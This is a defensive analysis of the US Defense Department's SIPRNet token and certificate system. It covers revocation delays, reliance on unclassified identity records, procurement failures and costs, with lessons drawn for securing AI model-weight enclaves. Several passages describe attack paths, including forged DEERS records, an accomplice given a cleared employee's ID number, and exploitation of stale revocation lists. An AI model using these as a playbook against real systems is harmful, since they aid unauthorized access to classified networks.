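The planner or a supervisor can request this. A supervisor may also request suspension if a token holder fails to appear for duty. Each request must estimate how long the problem will take to resolve. The RA officer reviews the suspension at the end of that period or monthly, whichever is sooner, and must revoke the certificates if the period runs out without a request for an extension.

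The planner may not use the suspended key to ask for it to be restored, since a thief could do the same. But anyone who has a key may use it to sign a request to revoke it, even if the key may be stolen, because a thief who did this would only make the token useless.

If the token is definitely lost or stolen, the CA must revoke every certificate on it, and nobody may put new keys on that token. Staff must destroy it if it turns up. Revocation is permanent, so the planner has to go through the four checks again to get a replacement.

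When an owner returned a token in 2011, the Air Force PKI System Program Office had LRAs request revocation, erase the chip and give the token to someone else. They could reuse it because it had no name or photograph on it. CNSS allows staff to skip revocation for a returned token only if they have no reason to suspect theft of the key, protect the token until they erase or destroy it, and record having done so.

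### Revocation

A CA must revoke a certificate when the facts it was based on are no longer true. It would have to revoke the planner's certificates if the planner lost the Secret clearance or the Secret-level account, left the organization, broke the user agreement or might have exposed the private key. Anyone can ask an RA to revoke a certificate if they give a reason, but the RA must authenticate the request because an attacker could otherwise lock people out with false requests.

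The software did not always carry out revocations. During the 2016 test, an RA running a report came across about 500 certificates that were still active although RAs had terminated their tokens. The system should have revoked them automatically. DOT&E does not say how many of these tokens were lost rather than recovered and erased. An active certificate does no harm if its private key no longer exists, but one on a lost token could still work for anyone who knew the PIN.

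A thief with the planner's unlocked token might also use it to sign a request for a new certificate. Revoking only the old certificate would then leave the thief with a working credential. So if a key may have been compromised when it signed a request, CNSS requires the CA to revoke the resulting certificate and any others that trace back to that key.

The same reasoning applies on a larger scale to the staff. If someone may have stolen an RA's key, the response has several steps:

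1. The CA revokes the RA's own certificate.
2. Investigators work out the earliest date on which the theft could have happened.
3. The CA revokes every certificate that the RA has approved since that date.
4. A security auditor looks for escrowed keys that the thief could have obtained, and the CA revokes the certificates for those too.

Most of the people affected will have done nothing wrong. If an office approved 70 tokens a day, the rate at Ramstein, and a theft went unnoticed for ten working days, 700 people would lose their credentials and the CA would revoke 2,100 certificates, three for each token. But the alternative is to decide which of the 700 tokens are genuine using records the thief may have falsified.

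CNSS applies the same rule to trusted agents' keys. It also applies the rule when RA staff are dismissed for negligence, unless the certificates were clearly issued before the negligence. The Air Force PKI System Program Office notes that DoD's cyber defense command can close an RA or LRA that fails to follow the rules, and may revoke certificates that relied on registration there.

All this depends on the CA having a record of who approved each certificate and when, so CNSS requires it to keep that evidence for at least ten and a half years. A lab that recorded who approved each employee's access to its weights could cancel a compromised administrator's approvals in the same way. Without those records, it would have to either trust all its existing accounts or replace them all.

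### How long could a stolen token keep working?

Suppose someone steals the planner's token and knows the PIN. The planner reports the theft to an RA at 8:00 on Monday morning. CNSS sets a time limit for each step that follows:

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday, 2:00 p.m. | The CA publishes a new CRL, within 6 hours of the report |
| Monday, 8:00 p.m. | The central repository collects the CRL, within 6 hours of publication |
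| Tuesday, 2:00 a.m. | Agencies collect it from the central repository, which they must check at least every 6 hours |

The total is 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 hours. The revocation officially takes effect when the CA publishes the list on Monday afternoon, but a server at another agency may not receive the list until early Tuesday.

The rules allow at most 18 hours for these three steps, and the usual delay may be much shorter. A CA can publish sooner, and some systems may be able to get the list directly from the agency that runs the CA. But the 18 hours begin only when the RA receives the report. If the thief took the token on Friday evening and the planner noticed on Monday, the thief would have had the weekend as well.

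The 6-hour limit for publishing applies only to a lost or compromised key. Other revocations, such as those for people changing jobs, can wait for the next regular CRL, which the CA must issue at least every 24 hours. If the RA validates a request less than two hours before a list is due, the revocation may wait for the following list. Even if the CA publishes each list immediately, a revocation can therefore take up to 26 hours to be published and 12 more to be distributed, or about 38 hours.

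The 18-hour figure also doesn't cover the last step, in which a server fetches the list from its agency's repository. CNSS lets each system's owner decide how often to do this. Many systems keep a copy of the last list they downloaded, and each list has an expiry time. If a CA issues a list every 24 hours, each list can expire as late as seven days after issue.

Suppose the CA issued a list at 7:00 on Monday morning, an hour before the planner's report, and set it to expire after seven days. A server that downloaded this list and kept it until it expired could accept the stolen token until 7:00 the following Monday, even if the CA, the repositories and the server's owner had all followed the rules.

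Long-lived revocation lists help keep systems usable during an outage. If the lists expired after a few hours, a broken link or a failed CA could lock everyone out of systems they need for military operations. An up-to-date status responder avoids the problem of old lists, but CNSS makes responders optional, and they also need a working connection.

DOT&E reported that from April to June 2016, performance problems in the token management system made it harder for every service and agency using it to issue and revoke certificates.

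Administrators can disable the planner's account without waiting for the CRL. The login then fails even if the server still accepts the certificate. This may well be the fastest way to protect one system. But the token may also give access to accounts at other agencies, and administrators there would each have to disable those accounts, whereas a revocation eventually reaches every agency.

Revocation also doesn't affect accounts that use passwords. The Department of the Air Force lists several kinds of system that may still use them, including closed networks, emergency and backup accounts, and deployed units with poor connections. If the planner had one of these accounts, someone would have to remember to close it separately.

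## Where do the classified systems still depend on unclassified ones?

A SIPRNet server should not accept an office smart card, but the staff who issue SIPRNet tokens still rely on unclassified systems. For example, they accept office cards as proof of identity and get most of the personnel records they use from an unclassified database.

Suppose an attacker has taken over DoD's unclassified identity systems. The attacker can change any record in them and make a genuine CAC in any name, but controls nothing on SIPRNet.

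### Office cards as proof of identity

An applicant for a SIPRNet token can present a valid PIV card instead of the two identity documents otherwise required. DoD treats the CAC as its version of the PIV card, so most DoD applicants already carry one.

A stolen CAC would not help the attacker much here, because the applicant has to appear in person and the card has its owner's photograph on it.

A genuine card in a false name is more dangerous, because an officer who inspects it will find no sign of forgery. Checking electronically with the issuer would not help either, because the attacker, who controls the issuer's systems, can make them confirm the card. The card might also pass the citizenship check, since CNSS accepts government identification that shows citizenship.

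The clearance and account checks limit the damage, because an invented person should have neither a clearance nor an account. The attacker would do better to make a card with an accomplice's photograph and the name of a real employee who has both.

### Edge devices

In one case, CNSS lets a person request a Secret-level certificate by logging in on an unclassified network. The certificate is for an edge device, which connects a Secret network to an unclassified one so that a site can send encrypted Secret data across it. The data is encrypted in two layers, and the edge device's certificate is for the outer one.

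Every device certificate needs a sponsor, a named person who is responsible for it. Sponsors normally prove their identity with their own Secret-level credential. But at a new site, the sponsor may be unable to reach a Secret network until the edge device is working, and the device needs its certificate first. CNSS gets around this as follows:

1. The sponsor logs in on an unclassified network with a PIV card or a PIV-I card, a similar card from an issuer outside the federal government.
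2. The RA confirms that the sponsor has a Secret-level account and credential, that the device is an approved one, and that the sponsor may request a certificate for it.
3. The CA issues the certificate, and a trusted agent gives the sponsor a copy.
4. Within five days of issue, the sponsor must use the new connection to prove possession of the Secret-level credential. If the sponsor doesn't, the CA must revoke the device's certificate.

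An attacker who controlled the sponsor's PIV card could impersonate the sponsor in step 1 without meeting anyone. The request would still have to be for an approved device and come from someone with authority to make it.

If the attack worked, the attacker could have a valid certificate for five days. The RA might then treat the missed deadline as a routine revocation, which can take about 38 hours to reach every agency. The attacker could therefore use the certificate for about six and a half days (120 + 38 = 158 hours), and longer at any server still using an old revocation list.

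The certificate would not let the attacker log in as a person. CNSS keeps the keys for the outer layer cryptographically separate from all other keys on the network, so an attacker who got through that layer would still have to get through the inner one. Edge-device certificates also have their own policy identifier, which other systems can reject.

### Personnel records

The Defense Manpower Data Center runs DoD's main personnel database, the Defense Enrollment Eligibility Reporting System (DEERS). The Department of Defense (2019) lists it as an unclassified system at a computing center in Columbus, Ohio.

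SIPRNet has its own version of DEERS, called Secret DEERS. DOT&E reported in 2012 that DEERS supplied the personnel data for CAC certificates, while Secret DEERS supplied it for SIPRNet token certificates. According to DOT&E's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2*, the token management system still used Secret DEERS as its authoritative source in 2017.

According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Reference Design* (2020), DoD manages most people's identity data in the Person Data Repository on the unclassified NIPRNet and uploads a subset of it to a matching repository on the Secret-level SIPRNet. FedScoop gives "Person Data Repository" as another name for DEERS, so the SIPRNet repository is almost certainly Secret DEERS. Staff can manually register people who need SIPRNet credentials but are not in the unclassified repository.

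Secret DEERS is a separate database, but most of its data comes from the unclassified side. The unclassified repository collects records from the military services' personnel databases and from a NIPRNet system for contractors. If an attacker altered a record in any of these, the change could reach SIPRNet with the next upload.

An attacker who changed a record could make an invented person look real to an RA officer, or stop a real person from getting a token. The change would not give the attacker a private key or a connection to SIPRNet.

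The attacker might also be able to get an accomplice with a clearance into someone else's account. The upload keeps each person's identifying number the same on both networks, and many DoD systems use that number to match a certificate to an account. If the attacker put another employee's number in the accomplice's record, the accomplice's next token could open that employee's account. An officer might notice that the number on the accomplice's CAC was different, but the attacker could change the CAC too.

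The Defense Manpower Data Center searches the unclassified repository every day for people who have more than one identity. This search could catch a second record for a real employee, but not an invented person with only one record.

CNSS's rules for RAs don't cover DEERS, because CNSS doesn't count outside databases that help verify applicants as part of the registration system. DEERS has its own security controls, which may have needed a lot of work in 2012, when the DoD Office of Inspector General (2012) made more than 30 recommendations to the Defense Manpower Data Center in a report on DEERS. The number doesn't show how serious the problems were, and the center has had 14 years to fix them.

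### Shared buildings, staff and suppliers

In 2012, the certificate authorities for both NIPRNet and SIPRNet were in the same two Defense Information Systems Agency centers, in Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, and Oklahoma City. A fire or a dishonest employee could affect both, although sharing a building does not give a hacker on NIPRNet a route to the SIPRNet equipment.

DOT&E described a planned test in December 2011 that successfully moved operations from one center to the other, so losing one building need not stop the service. The main protection against a dishonest employee is the rule that two people must be present to access a CA's equipment. CNSS also requires that the equipment be used for nothing else.

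The military services and defense agencies appoint registration staff for both hierarchies, and the Defense Information Systems Agency audits the registration authorities (RAs) for both. An attacker who read an RA officer's unclassified email might learn who was about to enroll, and could send the officer a convincing false request. The officer uses a separate credential for registration work, so the attacker could not approve a certificate with the email login, but could still bribe an officer who served both networks.

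The two networks also share suppliers. General Dynamics was the main contractor for the certificate program on both networks in 2012 and 2017, and 90Meter and SafeNet were the other major contractors. If someone hid malicious code in a supplier's product, administrators might install the code on both networks themselves. The NSA's approval process for cryptographic hardware should catch some faults but might miss one that a skilled attacker hid.

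Blank tokens are another part of the supply chain. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Accountability of Public Key Infrastructure Tokens* (2023) found that token inventories before April 2022 were inaccurate. DoD buys SIPRNet tokens from two manufacturers. Its PKI program office manages orders from one, and the Defense Manpower Data Center, which also runs the system that issues CACs, manages orders from the other.

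A missing blank token gives a thief no access, because it holds no keys or certificates. The greater danger is probably that someone could add tampered tokens to the stock without anyone noticing. The program office has since tightened its controls on ordering, storage and delivery, and now checks its inventory against its records every quarter.

### Trust in outside issuers

A cross-certificate is a certificate that a certificate authority (CA) in one hierarchy signs for a CA in another. It lets computers that trust the first hierarchy accept certificates from the second, even though the second hierarchy's root is not in their trust stores. A cross-certificate affects every login that relies on it, unlike an identity card shown at an enrollment desk.

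CNSS allowed cross-certificates for agencies' older Secret-level systems while the agencies moved to the shared hierarchy. Each agency had to set up a certificate authority under the shared root by October 1, 2012. CNSS also allows cross-certificates for approved outside organizations, after both sides sign an agreement that lists any CNSS requirements the outside system does not meet.

Controlling DoD's unclassified certificate authorities would not help the attacker here unless someone had cross-certified them. The rules should prevent that, because CNSS assesses outside issuers on their ability to protect Secret data on Secret networks or links to those networks.

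But trust can pass along a chain. If an approved partner has cross-certified an unclassified hierarchy of its own, a certificate from that hierarchy might lead back to the NSA's root. CNSS recommends that software reject a chain unless a single policy applies to every certificate in it, counting policies that the two sides have agreed to treat as equivalent. Because this is a recommendation, the protection depends on how administrators configure their servers.

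The Department of Defense also describes gateways for users from allied Secret networks and JWICS. The user's home network checks the login and sends a signed statement to the gateway. The gateway verifies the signature and signs the statement again with a key that DoD's Secret systems trust. These systems then admit the user without checking the original credential.

As with single sign-on, an attacker who took over the partner's login service could impersonate any of its users, but only to reach material those users may see. In 2020, the department acknowledged that its gateways had limited functions and might not be able to verify or re-sign the statements. The partner networks are also classified, though, so taking over NIPRNet would not be enough for this attack.

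### Evidence at enrollment and trust at login

SIPRNet relies on the ordinary identity system for evidence of a person's identity when they enroll for a token. An officer looks at the person's CAC once, makes the other checks, and approves a new credential with new keys. The CAC is not used for the person's later SIPRNet logins. If SIPRNet instead trusted the ordinary system at every login, an attacker who took over that system could immediately pose as any SIPRNet user.

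Suppose an AI lab lets 1,000 people use its weight enclave and rechecks each in person every six years. An attacker then controls the lab's office identity system for 30 days. If the enclave uses the office login, all 1,000 accounts are at risk. If the enclave only uses office records as evidence at enrollment, about 1,000 × 30 ÷ (6 × 365) ≈ 14 people would have their regular check in that time. The attacker could also try to add false applicants, but would have to get a person past staff for each one.

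DoD relies on the CAC more heavily when it issues certificates for unclassified mobile phones. The requester proves their identity by logging in with a CAC or another DoD hardware token, and the new certificate carries the same name. Someone who took over the card might therefore be able to use it to get a second credential.

The edge-device rule falls between these two approaches. The sponsor logs in with an office card instead of meeting an officer, but must confirm the request with a Secret-level credential within five days.

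Evidence that is checked only once goes out of date. The Department of Defense (DoD) notes that local systems may check a person's Common Access Card at registration and then create a username with no link to the person's DoD identity. An attacker can't affect that account by changing the DoD record, but the account also won't close automatically when the department records that the person has left.

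A lab could reduce this problem by letting its personnel system close enclave accounts but not open them. An attacker who took over the personnel system could then disrupt work by locking people out, but could not give anyone access.

### False records and genuine cards

The difference between evidence and trust matters less if the attacker can falsify all the evidence. The system that issues CACs uses the unclassified Person Data Repository both to get a person's details and to confirm that the person may have a card. Since that repository also feeds Secret DEERS, one false record could produce both a genuine CAC and a matching record on SIPRNet. An RA officer who compared the two might mistake them for independent sources.

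The table shows how three versions of this attack would fare against the four enrollment checks.

| What the attacker has | Identity | Citizenship | Clearance | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine card for an invented person | Passes | May pass | Fails | Fails |
| The same card and a false clearance record | Passes | May pass | Passes | Should fail |
| Genuine card with an accomplice's photograph and a cleared employee's name | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

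CNSS requires the clearance check to use an official source but does not require that source to be on a classified network. If the clearance records were also on an unclassified network, the attacker might be able to change them too.

The account check would then have to stop the invented person. The check works if someone on the Secret side reviews each account request, but it is weaker if software creates accounts from personnel records. DoD's Identity Synchronization Service, which is on both networks, controls account creation for certain shared services using data that originates in the Person Data Repository. If it created a SIPRNet account because of a false record, the account check would rely on that same record.

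Impersonating a real employee is the most serious case, because the clearance and account are genuine. The officer might notice the impersonation if they know the employee, or might ask why someone who probably already has a token needs another. But none of the four checks requires the officer to speak to the employee's supervisor. The accomplice would still need to reach a SIPRNet computer, though the false CAC might help with that, since DoD also uses CACs to control entry to buildings.

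An in-person check still helps against an attacker who works entirely from abroad, because someone has to risk appearing at the desk. But to detect a well-prepared impostor, the officer needs evidence that the attacker could not have changed, such as confirmation from a supervisor who knows the applicant by sight. That would be easier to arrange at a lab where a few hundred people work with the weights than across DoD, which in 2011 planned to issue SIPRNet tokens to about 500,000 users.

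## What has the separate system cost in people, equipment and time?

A SIPRNet token costs about $10, but DoD needed more than ten years to build a reliable way of supplying and tracking tokens. In that time, tokens failed in war zones, the military services had to ration them, and officials lost track of more than 143,000.

Most of the public evidence comes from the annual reports of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. DOT&E judges whether a system is "effective", meaning people can do their jobs with it, and "suitable", meaning the military can keep it supplied, maintained and staffed. It usually rated SIPRNet tokens effective, but for much of the period it did not rate the arrangements for supplying them as suitable.

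The same program also had to deliver device certificates and a new token for administrators on NIPRNet, so not all of its delays and costs come from SIPRNet tokens.

### A token for every user

In a trial in June 2010, registration staff could issue SIPRNet tokens efficiently, and people could use them to sign and encrypt messages and log in to websites. But about 10 percent of the tokens were defective, according to *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2 Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (Gould, Aronin and Bronson, 2015), a study of the program's delays that the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses did for the Pentagon.

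The NSA, which managed the program, limited its next order to 25,001 tokens and arranged laboratory tests that simulated three years of wear. The tokens passed, although static electricity from a person's body could damage them. In the main test in 2011, DOT&E counted 58 reported failures among 17,194 tokens issued over seven months, about 0.3 percent.

Supplying the tokens was a bigger problem, because DoD had no settled process for buying, distributing and tracking them. DOT&E warned that large backlogs were likely. In October 2011, the department's chief information officer nevertheless ordered the military services and agencies to give tokens to all SIPRNet users, about 500,000 people, by the end of 2012. The order was meant to stop people from using SIPRNet anonymously.

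By mid-October 2012, the services and agencies had received more than 530,000 tokens, enough for everyone, but had issued only about 78,300, or about 15 percent. DOT&E blamed backlogs in registering and enrolling users, and noted that there were too few registration staff to help with other tests planned for the following year.

To reach 500,000 users on time, staff would have had to issue the other 421,700 tokens in 11 weeks, or about 7,700 every weekday. DoD had more than 100 issuing sites. If 100 of them had each matched the 70 tokens a day that Ramstein Air Base said it could issue, they would have issued 7,000 a day. The target was physically possible, but nearly every site would have had to work at the pace of a well-prepared base.

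New machines called bulk formatters prepare many blank tokens at once, which frees registration staff for other work. DoD had 15 in use by late 2012 and was buying 35 more.

It is unclear how many people had tokens by the deadline. DOT&E reported in 2013 that DoD had met the order "for the initial target population", but did not give that population's size. Gould and colleagues concluded that the services and agencies had "largely met" the order. Either the services and agencies issued tokens much faster in the last few weeks of 2012, or the initial population was well below 500,000. Some contractors, intelligence staff and people supporting tactical operations still had no token in 2013.

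### Why DoD underestimated the work

In October 2013, the NSA declared a "critical change", a formal admission that the program had exceeded limits set by law. The program could not be ready for a decision on full deployment within five years of its start and was more than a year behind the estimate given to Congress. A new estimate then put its lifetime cost more than 25 percent above the original. The original estimate had not properly counted the cost of running the system for ten years, so part of the increase came from routine expenses DoD should have expected.

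Gould and colleagues concluded that the delay happened mainly because, from the beginning, the organizations involved did not understand how much work it would take to track and manage SIPRNet tokens.

The earlier success of the unclassified system may have misled them. DOT&E's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)* covers a test of that system in February and March 2008, after which the office rated it effective and suitable. But the system's developers had not needed to create a card or a way to distribute one, because DoD already had the CAC, along with staff, equipment and software for ordering and issuing it.

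SIPRNet had none of this. DoD gave the two stages of the program roughly equal development funding, even though the later one had to create a new token, a supply system and several other capabilities. The program office told investigators that it had not used its NIPRNet experience as a guide because it did not think that experience applied. Gould and colleagues, however, thought a closer look at NIPRNet would have shown that SIPRNet needed its own equivalent of the CAC's issuing system.

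Without a central inventory system, each service tracked its tokens in its own way, often by typing entries into spreadsheets. The Defense Manpower Data Center, which already handled supplies of CACs, demonstrated a central system in February 2012. It could track a shipment to a distribution site but couldn't track a token to its user, so the services had to keep using their spreadsheets.

The inventory system was also on a different network from the token management system, which recorded the certificates on each token. Staff had to keep the two in agreement by hand as tokens moved from warehouse to user and back, which added to the work of staff whom Gould and colleagues described as already overburdened. The separation directly caused this extra work, because software on a single network could have passed each update between the systems automatically. DOT&E thought that putting both systems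 on the same network should reduce the work, but DoD suspended development of the inventory system because of budget constraints.

Software updates could also create work. One release let staff blacklist lost or damaged tokens so that nobody could reissue them. It worked on all 23 tokens that testers blacklisted, but it also stopped local staff from reformatting good tokens that users had returned, so an RA had to step in.

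Gould and colleagues mostly blamed poor performance by government staff, including managers who did not ask users what they needed and users who did not speak up. They also thought the NSA was the wrong organization to run the program, because it mainly buys goods and services and this program required development work. They suspected that pressure to meet the order of October 2011 had led the program to begin tests before it was ready, but they did not think the order had caused the delay, since the original plan already called for issuing all the tokens by March 2013.

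The Pentagon's acquisition chief recertified the program to Congress in July 2014, which allowed it to continue. According to DOT&E, the program did no operational testing that fiscal year because of the disruption.

### Failures and rationing

The low failure rate of 2011 did not last. Gould and colleagues and DOT&E give these figures:

| Date | Source of the figure | Tokens that failed |
|---|---|---|
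| June 2010 | First trial | About 10 percent |
| 2011 | Main test | About 0.3 percent |
| 2013 | Reports from users | As much as 15 percent |
| February 2014 | Reports from Jordan | Up to 50 percent |
| February 2014 | Reports from US Southern Command | 30 percent |

The later figures are less reliable than the test results. Units with many failures may have been more likely to report them, and DOT&E found that the program was not tracking failures accurately. But a rise in failures is plausible, because the laboratory had tested heat, moisture and rough handling but not the effect of repeatedly inserting a token into a reader. Engineers later suspected that this stress was a leading cause of failure, and DoD began planning to require protective sleeves.

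On a network that accepts only tokens, a user whose token fails can't log in, and the failure could take up far more than $10 worth of their time. In Afghanistan, numerous locations reportedly lost access to SIPRNet because of token failures, and people at some camps had to travel elsewhere for a replacement.

The need for replacements also put pressure on quality checks. In 2014, DOT&E reported that the Marine Corps and Air Force would receive 65,000 tokens of a new version before the NSA had certified the tokens' operating system.

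In December 2015, DOT&E warned in a memo that unreliable tokens were still interfering with missions. The services then had to ration tokens in fiscal year 2016. DOT&E attributed the shortage to poor supply planning, high failure rates and delays in obtaining new types of token. Registration staff also had to replace failed tokens during the surge of three-year renewals.

The software added to the burden on staff and users. Staff had to find and correct faults, such as the 500 or so unrevoked certificates and trusted agents' excess privileges, while the system was in use. The program also lacked a realistic test laboratory and repeatedly tested its software on the live system, which DOT&E said had overtaxed the users who took part.

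To improve the supply, DoD bought 566,500 tokens from a second manufacturer, Giesecke & Devrient. The services then discovered that these tokens did not work with some thin and zero clients, terminals that rely on a central server for most or all of their computing. DOT&E reported in 2017 that the program office had known about the problem since December 2016 but had not looked for its cause.

The new tokens lasted much longer. In a test with 365 users, their estimated mean time to failure was 26,605 hours, compared with 1,175 hours for a token from SafeNet, the original supplier. If tokens fail at a constant rate and are used for an hour a day, about 96 percent of the new ones would last three years, compared with 39 percent of the SafeNet ones. Most people in the test may have used their tokens for less than an hour a day, but a small group used them much more.

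Neither token met the target of 43,000 hours, which assumed eight hours of use a day. DOT&E questioned whether such a high target was necessary, given how little most people used their tokens.

The same test saved some labor. Fifty users renewed their own certificates in the 60 days before expiry, although some still needed help from an RA. Software also terminated about 8,000 expired tokens in one batch, so staff could reuse them without revoking each one by hand.

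### Missing tokens and a late recovery

By 2018, DOT&E considered the token system suitable for daily operations but not for long-term use. It cited poor coordination among help desks, weak control over software changes and gaps in the process for certifying new tokens. According to DOT&E, the NSA set up a working group in fiscal year 2020 to deal with tokens incompatible with users' equipment.

After a test from November 2020 to March 2021, DOT&E reported that more than 143,000 tokens, worth over $1.4 million, were unaccounted for. It rated the token management system unsuitable because of this and other problems with ordering. The missing tokens equaled more than a quarter of the number of users DoD had planned for in 2011. Some may have been in storerooms or with users whose tokens nobody had recorded properly, rather than stolen.

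DOT&E also complained that the program office had interfered with the collection of test data. It said the interference had not affected its ability to assess the system, but raised the matter with the NSA's leadership.

DoD changed its software and procedures for tracking orders, but recovery was slow. In its report for fiscal year 2023, DOT&E still rated token management unsuitable and called the lack of readiness for long-term operation "a recurring issue". A year later, DOT&E reported that a reassessment had shown significant improvement in how the central program, the services and the agencies tracked their tokens and reconciled their records. It still wanted closer monitoring of how manufacturers made the tokens.

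DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the latest public assessment, now rates token management as suitable "with limitations", which the office set out in a classified document in November 2024. The program had no operational testing in fiscal year 2025, so the rating is based on earlier work.

The NSA declared full deployment in April 2025, 12 years after the original target of March 2013. By 2016 the target had slipped to July 2018, and by 2021 to mid-2023. SIPRNet tokens account for only part of the delay. The NSA had delivered the main SIPRNet token system by 2018, and much of the remaining work concerned devices and the administrators' tokens for NIPRNet. The coronavirus pandemic also delayed testing.

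### Where the money goes

The best available estimate of a token's price is about $10, which comes from dividing $1.4 million by the 143,000 missing tokens. DoD may have paid different prices in other years or to different manufacturers, and the estimate doesn't include card readers or the software that connects a token to a computer.

At $10 each, 500,000 tokens would cost $5 million. If DoD replaced every token every three years, it would spend about $1.7 million a year, or $3.33 per user. Even if half the tokens failed early and needed replacing, the total would be only $2.5 million a year.

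Engineering costs more than the tokens themselves. AFCEA's *X Technologies Providing Public Key Infrastructure Software* describes a contract for software development and technical support worth up to about $38.3 million, which would buy 3.8 million tokens at about $10 each. The contract covers DoD's certificate systems generally, so only part of the money can count as a cost of SIPRNet. In July 2014, the Pentagon also authorized the token program to commit $10 million by the end of September to keep its services running while it reorganized. That would have bought a million tokens, although the program also had to pay for work on NIPRNet.

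People's time may also cost more than the tokens. Suppose enrollment takes an hour of the user's time, including travel and waiting, and half an hour of a staff member's, and that both people's time costs $50 an hour. Each enrollment then costs $75 in labor, more than seven times the price of the token, and enrolling 500,000 users costs $37.5 million. The actual times could be quite different, but at $50 an hour the labor would cost more than the token unless the two people spent less than 12 minutes in total.

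The low price also raises doubts about DoD's decision to reuse SIPRNet tokens, when it does not reuse CACs. Reuse saves a $10 card, but someone has to collect the old one, check that it works, erase it and record the change. At $50 an hour, 12 minutes of this work cancels the saving. DOT&E reported that tracking reused tokens properly would require a major redesign and "taxing procedures" that CACs did not need.

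A simpler rule, giving each token only one owner, might well have saved DoD money. It wouldn't have removed all of the work, because staff would still have had to revoke certificates and destroy the old tokens. Reusing tokens also helps during a shortage, when the alternative is to wait months for new stock.

### Would one system have been cheaper?

On the advice of the NSA's director, the Pentagon's acquisition chief told the program office to study whether the classified and unclassified networks could share a single token, a single infrastructure, or both. In April 2015, the acquisition chief concluded that combining the two systems would cost more and take longer without improving cybersecurity. According to DOT&E, the review delayed the program by six months.

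This seems at odds with the Air Force's view in 2011, when a single card was one of the department's long-term requirements. Giving people one card instead of two would have saved very little, since each token costs $10, and DoD would still have needed a chip that kept the two sets of keys apart.

The review is good evidence that merging the systems in 2015 would have been a mistake, but weaker evidence that separate systems were cheaper from the start. By 2015, DoD had built both sets of certificate authorities and most SIPRNet users had a token, so it had already paid many of the costs of separation and would have had to pay for the merger as well. An organization that had built neither system might find a shared one cheaper, but it would still need to consider what an intruder could do with a shared credential.

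### Registration offices and audits

The Air Force is moving to trusted agents at most bases, partly to reduce these labor costs. The Air Force PKI System Program Office plans to cut local registration sites from nearly 200 to about 30. Trusted agents need only an hour or two of training and no dedicated workstations, and each base can have as many as it likes.

Even after the change, specialists still have to start the requests for SIPRNet tokens. The Air Force planned to add a second full-time team of registration authorities, in Alabama, to the one in San Antonio. The new team was due to be ready by March 1, 2026, and the transfer of work was to begin on March 15 and take several months.

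The new team plans to work from 7:00 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. US Central time. In Germany, that shift would usually begin at 2:00 p.m., so a trusted agent there with a problem in the morning might have to wait several hours for help unless one of the remaining full offices was nearby. Centralizing the work may therefore save staff time but make users wait longer.

Poor audit results prompted the change. They included many critical findings, which the Air Force PKI System Program Office said created risks from both hackers and insiders. Inspectors must audit SIPRNet registration work every year, but NIPRNet registration work only every three years unless a site fails or the rules change substantially.

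Each site that handles SIPRNet tokens needs a SIPRNet audit every year, so using 30 sites rather than all 200 local sites means 30 audits a year instead of 200. The new rules call for two auditors for 30 sites. At that ratio, 200 sites would have needed about 13. Trusted agents are exempt from these audits, which saves work but also means that outside auditors inspect fewer of the people who check applicants.

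The Air Force PKI System Program Office published its plan before the transfer began, so its figures are targets, not results. The office expected to have two trained auditors by April 15, 2026. The cyber defense command wanted the services' own teams to inspect at least 60 percent of their sites in fiscal year 2026 and all of them within two years. Two signs of success would be fewer critical findings and no increase in the time users wait for a token.

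### Costs of scale and costs of a second credential

Some of DoD's problems came from its size and how it buys equipment. Others would arise in any organization that gave people a second, separate credential.

| Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Shipping and tracking tokens across more than 100 sites | Scale |
| Missed legal deadlines and recertification by the Pentagon | Government procurement rules |
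| 566,500 tokens that didn't work on some terminals | Buying in bulk before testing with users' equipment |
| Collecting, erasing and reissuing tokens | The decision to reuse them |
| A second enrollment, renewal and PIN reset for each user | The second credential |
| Separate software, support and audits | The second credential |
| Lost work when a token fails | The second credential, made worse by unreliable tokens |

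A smaller organization could avoid much of the work and expense that come with scale. With 1,000 users in one or two buildings, it could keep its blank tokens in a safe and count them by hand. It could also try a few tokens on every type of computer it owned before ordering the rest, and keep enough spares to replace a failed token the same day.

The separate system still required staff to check each person, replace forgotten PINs and revoke lost tokens. DOT&E found that letting trusted agents reset PINs significantly reduced the burden on registration authorities, which suggests that even this minor task had taken up a lot of specialists' time.

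Small size also has a disadvantage, because fewer users share the fixed cost of running the certificate system. If that cost were $2 million a year, it would come to $4 per user for 500,000 users but $2,000 per user for 1,000, on top of the cost of serving each user. A small organization would probably need a much cheaper system than DoD's, but it would still have to pay for enough people to maintain the certificate authority, respond to failures and cover absences.

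## Has separation kept out attackers and insiders?

Hackers have broken into the US government's unclassified systems many times, and officials have usually said that the intruders did not reach classified ones. Some of the largest known leaks from classified networks came from people with valid logins to those networks. This is roughly what we would expect if separation worked against outsiders but did little against insiders. However, separate credentials are only one of several barriers around a classified network, and the public record rarely shows which barrier stopped an intruder.

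### Break-ins to unclassified systems

In late 2014, the State Department noticed "activity of concern" in its unclassified email and took much of the system offline over a weekend to improve security. Nextgov's *State Department shuts down unclassified email network* (2014) dates the break-in to early October, around the time of a similar attack on the White House's unclassified network. A spokesperson and an unnamed official quoted by PBS both said that the hackers had not affected classified systems.

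Neither of them said whose logins the hackers had used. An office login should not have worked on the department's classified network, but the hackers had no known route to that network, so they may never have had a chance to try a login there.

The lack of a route matters because email is often only the first step. eWeek's *State Department Shuts Down Unclassified Network to Upgrade Security* quotes the head of Globalscape, a security firm, as saying that attackers break into email as a way in and then commonly install back doors so they can return. At an ordinary company, they might then reach the most valuable systems over the same network.

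Later breaches followed a similar pattern. In July 2015, the Pentagon took the Joint Staff's unclassified email offline for about two weeks after a break-in, which cut off about 4,000 people. Officials said the hackers had not taken classified information. In 2018, hackers got into the State Department's unclassified email again. KBZK's *State Department’s unclassified email system breached* (2018) reports that this affected less than 1 percent of employees' inboxes and that the department had detected no activity in its classified system, which does not rule out activity it failed to detect.

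The SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, reached much further. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network management software, then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. At some of these, they gained control of the service that signs login messages and could then pose as any employee, which is the danger of single sign-on described earlier.

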